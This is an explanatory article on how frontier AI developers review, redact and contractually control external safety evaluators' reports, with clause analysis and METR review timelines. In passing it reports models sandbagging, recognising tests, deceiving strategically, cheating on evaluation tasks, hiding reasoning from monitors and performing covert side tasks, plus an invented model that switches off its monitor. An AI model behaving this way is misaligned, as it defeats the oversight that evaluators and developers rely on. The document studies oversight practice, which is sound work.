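# How AI developers review and redact external evaluation reports before publication

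## External evaluations and why developers read the reports first

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of the evidence for its safety, by an organisation outside the company that built the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) arrange these evaluations mainly in the weeks before a release. They use the results to improve safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also use them to persuade governments and other stakeholders that a model is safe enough to deploy. Much of what the evaluator sees is confidential, so the developer often reads the draft report before it is published, a step called prepublication review. Depending on the contract,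 the developer may only comment on the draft, or the evaluator may need the developer's consent before publishing anything.

### Who tests frontier models

A small group of organisations does much of this work. METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone do dangerous biology, and Irregular tests offensive cybersecurity skills. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, as well as the safeguards meant to contain them.

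OpenAI named all six in its answers to the company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of them tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. METR had early access but chose not to evaluate the model directly, because it was short of capacity and already had a longer pilot under way with OpenAI. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta named eight organisations, including the consultancy Deloitte. The Chinese developer Z.ai had commissioned no outside testing before release.

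Some of these arrangements involve payment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay every outside assessor, in cash or in free use of its models, and the payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline, including METR, which accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but does take model access and free usage from developers. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it.

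The need for review comes from privileged access, and an evaluator can also test a model without the developer's help once the model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past work, starting with tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Most entries are marked as partnerships, but the 2025 evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen are labeled "No company involvement". OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who independently test its released models may publish without its approval.

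### What evaluators receive

For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026).

Evaluators who work before release often start on an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may behave differently from the version customers eventually get. An evaluator who sees only refusals to discuss a pathogen cannot tell whether the model lacks the information or is only declining to give it. Developers can therefore supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI says that groups testing cybersecurity and biology have worked with models with and without safety mitigations.

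The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Evaluators want the raw version because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, or may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026) describes reading the chain of thought as a primary method for detecting when a model is aware of being tested, and notes that developers grant access to it voluntarily.

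Evaluators cannot learn some facts about a model by prompting it. For its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, METR sent the company a checklist about how it had trained and used the model. OpenAI replied, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. It published only a summary of the replies.

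One of those replies led METR to base a published conclusion partly on confidential information. METR wanted an upper bound on the time horizon OpenAI's models might reach six months later. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which it succeeds half the time. METR extrapolated a bound of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, based partly on a guess that OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally 60 days before release. OpenAI then shared confidential information relevant to METR's assumptions, and METR concluded that a more cautious bound of 20 hours was justified. The published report gives the 20-hour bound but not the confidential information, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment that the information supports it.

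Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into access to the model, access to information about it, and time. Model access has three levels. With "black-box" access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. "Grey-box" access adds partial views of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access lets the evaluator inspect those workings in full and retrain the model. They find that external evaluators are often restricted to black-box access. Helpful-only versions and raw reasoning still count as black-box in this scheme, so even the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement falls in the most limited category of model access.

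Evaluators also have little time to test. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. SecureBio had eight days with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and AISI received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days in, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and said it should ideally run its tests again.

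### Why access comes with a nondisclosure agreement

Under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), the evaluator promises not to pass on what it learns. OpenAI says it needs NDAs in order to share non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the developers, similarly recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and only after they have shown that they can protect it.

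Giving external evaluators access to a model carries several risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its size and architecture, which competitors would like to know. Someone who has studied a safety filter closely knows how to get past it, and leaked notes on this would help an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could put a helpful-only model to harmful use. An organisation that works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The researchers think a deliberate leak is unlikely and expect that technical and legal safeguards can contain most of these risks.

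Attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. Two months later, attackers probed METR's infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR counted both incidents as near-misses.

METR (2026) describes precautions that go well beyond the terms of a contract. Staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers on an evaluation may see what the unreleased model writes. Everyone at METR refers to that model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff not to confirm that it lacks access to something, because enough such denials would reveal what it does have.

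A confidentiality agreement can cover much more than the documents a developer hands over. OpenAI's published contract terms, for instance, treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, along with the work an evaluator produces by using it. Under such terms, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish its own measurements before the model is released.

### Three ways for findings to emerge

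Findings can stay in a private report to the developer, and not always because the developer wants it that way. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, and gave some of the testing by CAISI and AISI as examples. A private report can still affect a release if the developer acts on it, but outsiders cannot check whether that happened.

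A second outlet is the system card, which the developer publishes around the time of a model's release to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The card may include an excerpt from the evaluator's report or a summary by the developer's staff. OpenAI says that it agrees on excerpts with the evaluator and sends summaries back for fact-checking, but that it makes the final decision on what the card includes. Google DeepMind likewise told the institute that it publishes high-level summaries and decides on their content. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists work published this way, in cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between August 2024 and July 2026. The February 2026 entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment.

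Evaluators have the most room to discuss their methods, doubts and disagreements in their own publications. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* analyses the model's deceptive tendencies in more depth than Apollo's contribution to the card and includes updated results on whether the model recognised tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results across many models released between 2022 and October 2025. Results from one evaluation can appear in all three outlets, and a passage missing from the system card may appear in the evaluator's own post.

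### The evaluator's report and the developer's risk report

Developers also redact risk reports, in which they set out their own argument about how much risk their models pose. While OpenAI may ask METR to remove passages from METR's report on its tests of an OpenAI model, Anthropic writes its own risk reports and removes passages itself before publication. An outside reviewer may have read the full text.

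METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* using an unredacted copy and other materials from Anthropic. The published review (METR, 2026) covers both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. A reviewer with this access can tell readers whether the missing passages would have changed their view of the argument. No outsider automatically does this for an evaluator's own report, because the people who know what is missing are the evaluator, who is bound by the NDA, and the developer that asked for the removal.

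Evaluators also publish their reviews of developers' risk reports, so a developer may want to read those in draft too. METR's home page lists its reviews of developers' risk assessments separately from its evaluations of models.

### What review can do to a sentence

Suppose an evaluator's draft says: "The developer trained this checkpoint with a method called Lantern, and in 12 of 40 runs the model switched off its monitor, so we consider monitoring alone an inadequate safeguard." The table shows how each kind of review, removal and contractual power would affect this sentence.

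| Term | Meaning | Effect on the invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Review for accuracy | The developer checks statements of fact | The developer's logs show 11 such runs, and the evaluator corrects the number |
| Review for confidentiality | The developer looks for information that it wants to keep from the public | The developer objects to the name "Lantern" |
| Marked redaction | A removal that the published text shows at the place where it occurred | "The developer trained this checkpoint with █████, and in 12 of 40 runs the model switched off its monitor…" |
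| Unmarked removal | A removal or rewording that the published text does not show where it occurred | "In 12 of 40 runs the model switched off its monitor…" |
| Approval right | A contractual rule that the evaluator may not publish without the developer's consent | The wording can stay the same, but the evaluator must wait for a yes |
| Veto | Use of an approval right to stop the whole report | The public sees neither this sentence nor the rest of the report |

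Removing "Lantern" doesn't change the finding. Removing "12 of 40" or the judgement at the end would be a material redaction, meaning one that hides content bearing on the report's conclusions or on the evaluator's disagreements with the developer. Rewording a passage without marking the change can hide just as much. If "12 of 40" became "in some runs", readers couldn't tell whether the report meant 12 runs or one.

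Reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy can go beyond those purposes. A developer that objects to the word "inadequate" may call this a correction, but it is disputing the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who only has to let the developer comment can keep the word and publish, while one whose contract requires the developer's approval has to decide whether the word is worth risking the whole report, even if nobody mentions a veto. OpenAI reviews and approves publications for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, which has published under such terms, accepts review for secrets as reasonable but tells its readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

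### The two interests

Developers have an interest in keeping sensitive information out of published reports, and the public shares part of that interest. A careless report could reveal a training method that is valuable to competitors, or a working technique for defeating a safety filter that criminals could use. Developers who cannot rely on evaluators' discretion may also share less with them, leaving them with little beyond the public version of the model.

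The public also has an interest in learning what developers would rather keep private. Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, which left readers with only OpenAI's assurance. Customers and legislators can act on findings like these only if they hear about them, and external evaluations are weak evidence of safety if only favorable results are published.

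A draft can often serve both interests, because the words that reveal the secret are not the ones that state the finding. This is harder when the same fact is both the secret and the finding. In the invented sentence, most readers don't need the name "Lantern". But if the evaluator had found that Lantern taught the model to switch off its monitor, the method's name would be both a trade secret and the most important thing in the report.

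## Contract terms that control publication

Outsiders rarely see the contracts that govern what an evaluator may publish. In November 2025, OpenAI published three paragraphs from its agreements with pre-deployment testers as an appendix to its post on external testing. It calls them "illustrative excerpts" and does not name the evaluators who signed them or say which paragraphs, if any, come from the same contract. The agreements may also contain terms that the appendix omits, and readers cannot tell from the appendix alone what METR or Apollo Research agreed to.

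The publication clause sets the conditions under which an evaluator may publish research. The confidentiality clause defines confidential information and restricts its use, and the exceptions clause lists information that the evaluator does not have to keep secret. The first two clauses use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator. The exceptions clause uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" instead, so it probably comes from a different type of agreement.

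### Conditions for publishing

The publication clause covers "Supplier Work Product", which appears to mean whatever the evaluator produces under the contract. The evaluator either "retains" the right to use this work for research and academic publication, or receives that right back from OpenAI under a licence. The licence back implies that some contracts give OpenAI the rights to the evaluator's work. Under such a contract, an evaluator who ignored the conditions would breach confidentiality and also use material without a licence.

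The evaluator must meet three conditions to publish. The use must be non-commercial. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI for review and written approval before "any publication or disclosure", even if the draft contains no confidential information.

OpenAI did not publish a definition of "commercial". The word matters to evaluators that sell their services, because a well-received report can bring in customers. When OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute which evaluators had no material commercial dependency on it, it did not include Irregular. Irregular still published an assessment of GPT-5, which OpenAI cites as an example of work released after OpenAI's review, so a business relationship evidently does not rule out publication.

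A contract that requires approval before "disclosure" covers more than publication. An evaluator would also need approval to present unpublished numbers at a workshop, send a draft to an outside statistician or brief a legislator's staff on the work.

The publication clause does not set a deadline for OpenAI to respond or list acceptable reasons for refusal, though other parts of the contract might. If OpenAI rejected a draft for reasons other than confidentiality or factual accuracy, the evaluator could cite OpenAI's public statement of the review's purpose. The evaluator might be able to enforce that statement, depending on the rest of the agreement.

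Permission to disclose confidential information is separate from approval of the draft, although one letter could grant both. An evaluator could therefore benefit from negotiating disclosure early. For example, OpenAI could agree in writing, before testing begins, that the evaluator may publish scores from a particular checkpoint. The report would still need OpenAI's approval, but both sides would already have agreed that it could include the scores.

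### What counts as confidential

The publication clause and the confidentiality clause define confidential information differently. The publication clause gives a non-exhaustive list that includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work the evaluator created or discovered by using them. The confidentiality clause has broader categories: information about OpenAI's business, technology and research that the evaluator obtains while performing its services, all of the evaluator's work product, and the terms of the agreement.

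The publication clause does not list scores from publicly available models, but the confidentiality clause covers them if they count as work product. If both clauses belong to one contract, the evaluator may need advance permission even for these scores. If the clauses belong to different contracts, some of OpenAI's evaluators may have considerably more freedom than others.

The confidentiality clause also restricts what an evaluator may do with its own work, because the evaluator may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally, this means that an evaluator that wrote a new test under the contract could not then run it on Anthropic's next model. The publication clause may soften the restriction by permitting research uses, but only with OpenAI's approval. The restriction would seriously limit an organisation whose purpose is to compare models from different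 companies.

Three kinds of information fall outside the confidentiality clause:

- information that is public, or becomes public through no fault of the evaluator
- information that the evaluator can show it rightfully had before OpenAI disclosed it
- information that the evaluator rightfully received from someone else without restrictions

The second exclusion should protect an established set of tests, such as the Time Horizon 1.1 software tasks that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator has to prove that it already had the tests, so a dated copy is worth keeping.

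Raw chains of thought are harder to classify. Once OpenAI releases a model, the publication clause's list no longer includes its outputs. But ordinary users usually cannot read the raw reasoning, and an evaluator sees it only because OpenAI gave it special access. OpenAI could therefore treat the reasoning as information the evaluator obtained while performing its services, which remains confidential after launch. According to Sato, a METR staff member, the material METR redacted from its GPT-5 report included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

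### When a model stops being non-public

A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's "proposed publication date", so whether a result is confidential can depend on when the evaluator proposes to publish it. Suppose an evaluator tests a version in May and OpenAI launches the same version in July. The publication clause lists the score as confidential if the evaluator proposes to publish in June, but not if it proposes August. Waiting removes one obstacle to publication, but the public then learns of the finding only after people have begun using the model.

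The definition covers "versions and snapshots" as well as whole models. Evaluators often receive early checkpoints. Under this wording, results from those checkpoints stay confidential even after the final version launches, until OpenAI releases the checkpoints themselves, which it may never do.

If OpenAI never releases a version with weaker safeguards, such as the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that METR received, an evaluator bound by the publication clause would also need permission to report results from it, no matter how long after launch. Readers could then lose some of the most useful evidence about risk.

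Even a small late change to a model could have this effect. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that there were "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released. Google DeepMind has not published contract wording like OpenAI's, but if it used the same definition, an evaluator's results from the earlier version could count as coming from a snapshot the public never received. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had released the version of Grok 4 used in its final round of safety evaluations, which would avoid the problem.

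Under this definition, if alarming test results persuade OpenAI to cancel a release, the results stay non-public because the model does. A finding serious enough to stop a launch would then be harder to publish than a milder finding about a model that customers can use. The public arguably has less need to know about a model it will never encounter, though the developer's own staff may already be working with it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI told the institute that external safety tests finished after broad internal deployment.

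The phrase "general public" leaves another gap, because a developer can offer a model only to approved companies or security researchers. The appendix does not specify whether this counts as release to the general public, though on an ordinary reading it would not count.

### Disclosing the terms

The confidentiality clause covers the contract's own terms, so an evaluator may need permission to tell readers that OpenAI reviewed the report. For example, the sentence "OpenAI had to approve this post" describes a contractual term. It is probably safer for an evaluator to write only that it worked under an NDA, because the existence of an agreement is not obviously one of its terms.

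METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol begin with the same note, in which METR mentions a "standard NDA" and explains that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval. Since OpenAI had to approve the posts, it evidently accepted the note. METR attributes the requirement to the sensitive information it had received, whereas the publication clause requires approval whether or not a draft contains anything sensitive. METR does not say in the note whether it signed that clause.

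An evaluator that could not reach agreement with OpenAI might need permission even to say publicly that OpenAI had refused to approve its report.

OpenAI's public statements have loosened this restriction slightly. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, four months before the appendix appeared, OpenAI disclosed that results from the pre-release testing period were under NDA or required prior approval. Anyone may repeat terms that OpenAI has made public, but an evaluator who confirmed that its own contract contained the published wording would reveal a fact that OpenAI has not disclosed.

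A confidentiality agreement can include a one-sentence exception that lets evaluators describe the developer's review process without asking permission. Anthropic runs a private bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. Participants sign an NDA, but according to the Future of Life Institute they may disclose that the programme exists and that they take part. A similar exception in an evaluation contract would need to cover the review as well. OpenAI's bounty for biological risks in GPT-5.5 also came with an NDA, which covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

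### The two-year limit and other exceptions

The exceptions clause releases the evaluator from "the foregoing", meaning obligations in an earlier passage that OpenAI did not publish. Any one exception is enough to release the evaluator, whereas the publication clause requires the evaluator to meet every condition.

The first exception is that the obligation ends two years after disclosure, so an evaluator that received information in March 2026 could publish it from March 2028. But trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods easily fit this description. A safety test score fits it less well, although a developer might argue that the score reveals something about an unreleased product.

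A finding that becomes publishable under the two-year time limit will often concern a model that customers have stopped using, because developers release new models quickly. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later. An older finding could still help researchers who study trends across generations of models, or show that an earlier public account was incomplete.

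The clause also makes an exception for non-commercial research and academic publications, which may include information that OpenAI has approved in writing or that results from a version OpenAI has made generally available. The exception expressly excludes results from versions that were not generally available, so evaluators face the same difficulty with snapshots as under the publication clause. Without OpenAI's consent, a paper comparing a released model with an earlier, unreleased checkpoint could report only the released model's results.

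Unlike the published confidentiality clause, the exceptions clause also exempts independently developed information, but only if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. If a researcher learns from OpenAI how much computing power a model's training required and later estimates the same quantity from public data, the exception does not apply. A colleague who never heard OpenAI's figure could make and publish the estimate. METR's practice of limiting information to the researchers on each evaluation could help keep the exception available to its other staff, as well as help with security.

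Evaluators may also disclose information when a law or court order requires it. They must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceedings.

OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey describe a slightly different rule, under which the need for approval depends on when the evaluator ran the test. If an evaluator tests a version in August and OpenAI launches that exact version in September, the result arguably needs no approval after launch under the exceptions clause, because it comes from a generally available version. Under the survey answer, the result still needs approval because the evaluator obtained it before deployment.

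The evaluator can often avoid this uncertainty by repeating the test after launch through an ordinary customer account. This takes time and money, and it doesn't help with tests that depended on raw reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards.

### Four findings from one evaluation

An invented case shows how far the clauses differ. An evaluator tests a snapshot in June. OpenAI releases a later version in September, and the evaluator plans a non-commercial report for October with four findings:

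- The snapshot solved 31 of 50 tasks.
- The released model solved 24 of the same 50.
- OpenAI told the evaluator that training had used twice as much computing power as for the previous model.
- One task, which the evaluator designed for this project, required the model to repair a payroll program without opening a private file.

The table applies each clause separately.

| Finding | Publication clause | Confidentiality clause | Exceptions clause |
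|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the snapshot | Confidential, because the snapshot is still non-public in October; the evaluator needs advance permission and approval of the draft | Confidential as work product | The evaluator needs written approval, or must wait two years if the score is not a trade secret |
| Score from the released model | Not on the list of confidential items, but the evaluator needs approval if the score is work product | Confidential if it is work product | The evaluator may publish without approval |
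| Statement about training compute | The evaluator needs advance permission if the contract treats the statement as confidential, and approval of the draft | Confidential as information about OpenAI's technology | The evaluator needs written approval; the two-year limit is unlikely to help, because the figure is probably a trade secret |
| Task design | The evaluator needs approval if the task is work product; the task is also confidential if the evaluator created it by using the snapshot | Confidential if it is work product, unless the evaluator can prove it had the task beforehand | Probably outside the obligation, because the task is not OpenAI's information |

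The drop in score from 31 to 24 might mean that later training had made the model less capable, that the model had learned to refuse some tasks, or that it had begun to underperform deliberately. A reader who sees only the second score would not know that the score had dropped.

Whether the second score needs approval may depend on how the evaluator obtained it. The score looks like work product if the evaluator ran the test as part of its paid work for OpenAI. But if the evaluator used an ordinary account after launch and kept separate records, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming the result, and OpenAI's own survey answer would support publication.

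For the statement about compute, the evaluator could wait for OpenAI to announce the figure. If a newspaper published a leak, the evaluator could perhaps cite the article, but confirming the number would disclose what OpenAI had told the evaluator. Leaving out the number is not always enough, because a sentence such as "the improvement is about what we would expect from doubling the compute" reveals it even though the sentence reads as an opinion.

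The task design seems the least sensitive of the four, but it could still cause a dispute because evaluators often revise a task after watching a model attempt it. The evaluator might have written the payroll task in April, then added the private file in June because the snapshot solved the original too easily. It could show that it already had the April version, but the June version might count as work it created using a non-public model.

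### What other developers have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute treats freedom to publish as one of four dimensions of an evaluator's independence. In its survey, it asks developers to select from a list all the publication arrangements that applied to their latest model. The institute cannot verify the answers, and a selected option gives much less information than a contract clause would.

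In a 2026 survey, Anthropic selected the option that evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction, and said it had also provided its own summary of their findings. This leaves open whether evaluators only have to consider Anthropic's comments or need its consent. OpenAI selected the same option for work that needs its prior approval, so the option can include contracts that bar evaluators from publishing until the developer agrees.

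xAI gave the same answer about review for Grok 4, in the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. It said that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers, so outsiders cannot look for their reports or ask them about the terms. xAI did not respond to the 2026 survey, and nothing in its earlier answer shows whether the arrangement also covered later models.

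The only arrangement Google DeepMind reported in 2026 was writing its own summaries. This does not prove that its contracts prohibit evaluators from publishing. According to the Future of Life Institute, external testers of the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google DeepMind their analyses, raw data and evaluation materials. The company's experts then reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity of possible harms and wrote the reports themselves, so the company had no need to redact an evaluator's draft.

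The Future of Life Institute lists Meta's publication terms in 2026 as unspecified. Meta's safety documentation summarises Apollo Research's findings, but the summary does not show whether Apollo could have published a separate account.

Under one option in the survey, the developer commits in advance to reproduce an independently written report in its model card without redactions, which would give evaluators unusually strong protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not select it in 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, appears to have selected both this option and one under which the company publishes reports after possible redactions. The two answers are hard to reconcile without an explanation.

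METR's first Frontier Risk Report offers some evidence about companies that have not published their contract wording. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the project, which examined the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside the companies that build them. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, describes private reports for each company and a later step in which participants could approve non-public evidence. The approval it describes applies to particular evidence, while OpenAI's publication clause requires approval of the whole work.

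## How a draft moves from evaluator to publication

The evaluator makes the initial cuts to a draft, though a contract can give the developer the final say. METR has described its internal confidentiality rules and published dated accounts of several of its reviews, so outsiders can follow some of its drafts from the first exchange with the developer to publication.

### What evaluators leave out themselves

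Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, staff classify information about the models they test and about METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Researchers who test an unreleased model may not tell other colleagues how capable it is, when the evaluation will take place or which company built it. METR shares its own methods, tasks and software more freely inside the organisation, and eventually publishes much of that work.

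METR staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. They may point out that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. They should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a model that could do a certain task, because staff who have seen unreleased models would be hinting at what those models can do. The policy exempts official communications, so METR can make broad judgements in its published reports.

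Much of the policy aims to prevent accidental disclosures. METR warns staff about the names of calendar events, which appear on room-booking displays, and about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. Documents carry their confidentiality level as a prefix, and nobody can share one outside METR without explicitly marking it for external sharing. For each evaluation, METR makes a separate copy of its agent and analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

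These restrictions also limit who can criticise a draft before it is released. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. At first only a small team at METR could see the material, but METR could later share it with the rest of its core staff. METR also had permission to ask Apollo Research what it had observed while testing an early version of Opus 4. Without that permission, the two organisations probably could not have discussed their non-public knowledge of the same model.

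Evaluators also leave facts they cannot publish out of their drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, contains an example. Anthropic had written that the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR objected that this was weak evidence without an analysis of the cause. Anthropic then explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. The review mentions this explanation but does not include it. According to METR, one minor issue on a different subject was reworded after Anthropic reviewed the text, and there were no other redactions, so METR had evidently left the explanation out before submitting the text.

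### From first draft to publication

METR's accounts give enough dates to trace three of its reports from draft to publication. The first covers METR's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The second assesses Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and the third assesses a section on the danger that a model could automate scientific research, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

| Step | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated-research section |
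|---|---|---|---|
| METR receives the model or material | November 4, 2025 | February 11, 2026 | March 6, 2026 |
| METR sends a first draft | November 14 | February 25 | April 14 |
| METR sends the versions for publication | No separate date | March 4 | April 27 |
| METR publishes | November 19 | March 12 | May 8 |
| First draft to publication | 5 days | 15 days | 24 days |
| Versions for publication to publication | Unknown | 8 days | 11 days |
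| Whole process | 15 days | 29 days | 63 days |

METR sent its draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 14, and the final report was published five days later, with a weekend in between. METR may still have been running tests during those five days, because it describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks and sent the draft, which it called preliminary, after ten days. OpenAI had warned METR about a possible bug on November 12, and METR then collected new results. The published report uses these results except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint. Any new results in the draft were at most two days old.

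Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 with METR on February 11, and METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. METR sent its draft review two weeks later. In response, Anthropic revised its report and sent METR the new version on March 3. By the next day, METR had updated its review and submitted both the original and the updated review to Anthropic for publication review.

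The process for the automated-research section had an extra step in which METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on March 25, almost three weeks before sending a full draft, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could therefore answer individual objections before seeing how METR would combine them. METR sent two versions of the review on April 27, and its *Featured Research* dates the publication to May 8.

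These intervals measure the time between recorded events, not the time a developer spent reading or the delay it caused. METR does not say when either company finished its review. Anthropic could have cleared the Opus 4.6 review on March 5 and METR could have spent the following week preparing the post, or Anthropic could have taken until March 11. METR could resolve this by adding the date Anthropic finished to its appendix.

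The figures are also a poor basis for comparing the two companies. In November METR received a model to test, while in the other cases it received documents to assess. A report on an unreleased model may also have to wait for the launch, even if the developer finishes reading early, whereas Opus 4.6 was already public when METR completed its review. METR published all three reports, so the figures don't cover drafts that a developer held up indefinitely.

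An evaluator's conclusions can depend on how long a model has already been in public use. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In its review of the automated-research section, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The wait gave METR better evidence, but it also meant that the public was exposed to whatever risk the model posed before it could read METR's assessment.

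### Checking for secrets and checking facts

OpenAI's stated policy is to review drafts for both confidentiality and accuracy. METR describes a narrower review for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, based on an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, and was not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR had a similar understanding with Anthropic during the 2025 pilot.

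The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI also sent factual comments that METR was free to reject. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of OpenAI's review, or make any other changes that it considered problematic. It could still have made corrections that it welcomed. But the understanding was informal, and the formal rule still required OpenAI's approval.

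Checking for secrets takes different expertise from checking facts. A lawyer can recognise an unpublished training method in a draft, but is unlikely to know whether an evaluator scored a run correctly. At OpenAI, the communications and legal team reviewed METR's posts, which fits a check for secrets better than a check of measurements, although the team may have consulted researchers. At Anthropic, METR could discuss the substance with staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft risk report. The publication review came at the end, and METR says it was mainly meant to redact sensitive information.

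A developer that comments only on facts can still change a report's conclusions, because those conclusions depend on many small factual judgments. For example, METR's estimate that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes depended on which successful runs METR considered legitimate. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR's staff read those 27, judged that the model had cheated in 14, and scored the 14 as failures. If METR had counted them as successes, the estimate would have been about 3 hours and 48 minutes.

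METR also identified seven broken or ambiguous tasks. Leaving them out raised the original estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes. With both changes, the estimate was about 5 hours and 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure, and the top of the confidence interval was 17.4 hours.

METR ran these calculations to test its own result, and nothing in its account suggests that OpenAI asked for either change. But a developer could request both as factual corrections, by arguing that a particular run was not cheating or that a particular task was impossible. METR considered even the longest of these estimates far from concerning, but for a more capable model close to a danger threshold, the same two corrections could determine whether the evaluator reports that the model has crossed it.

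Corrections can also make a model look riskier. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

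Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, based on a test called SHADE-Arena. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The correction made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

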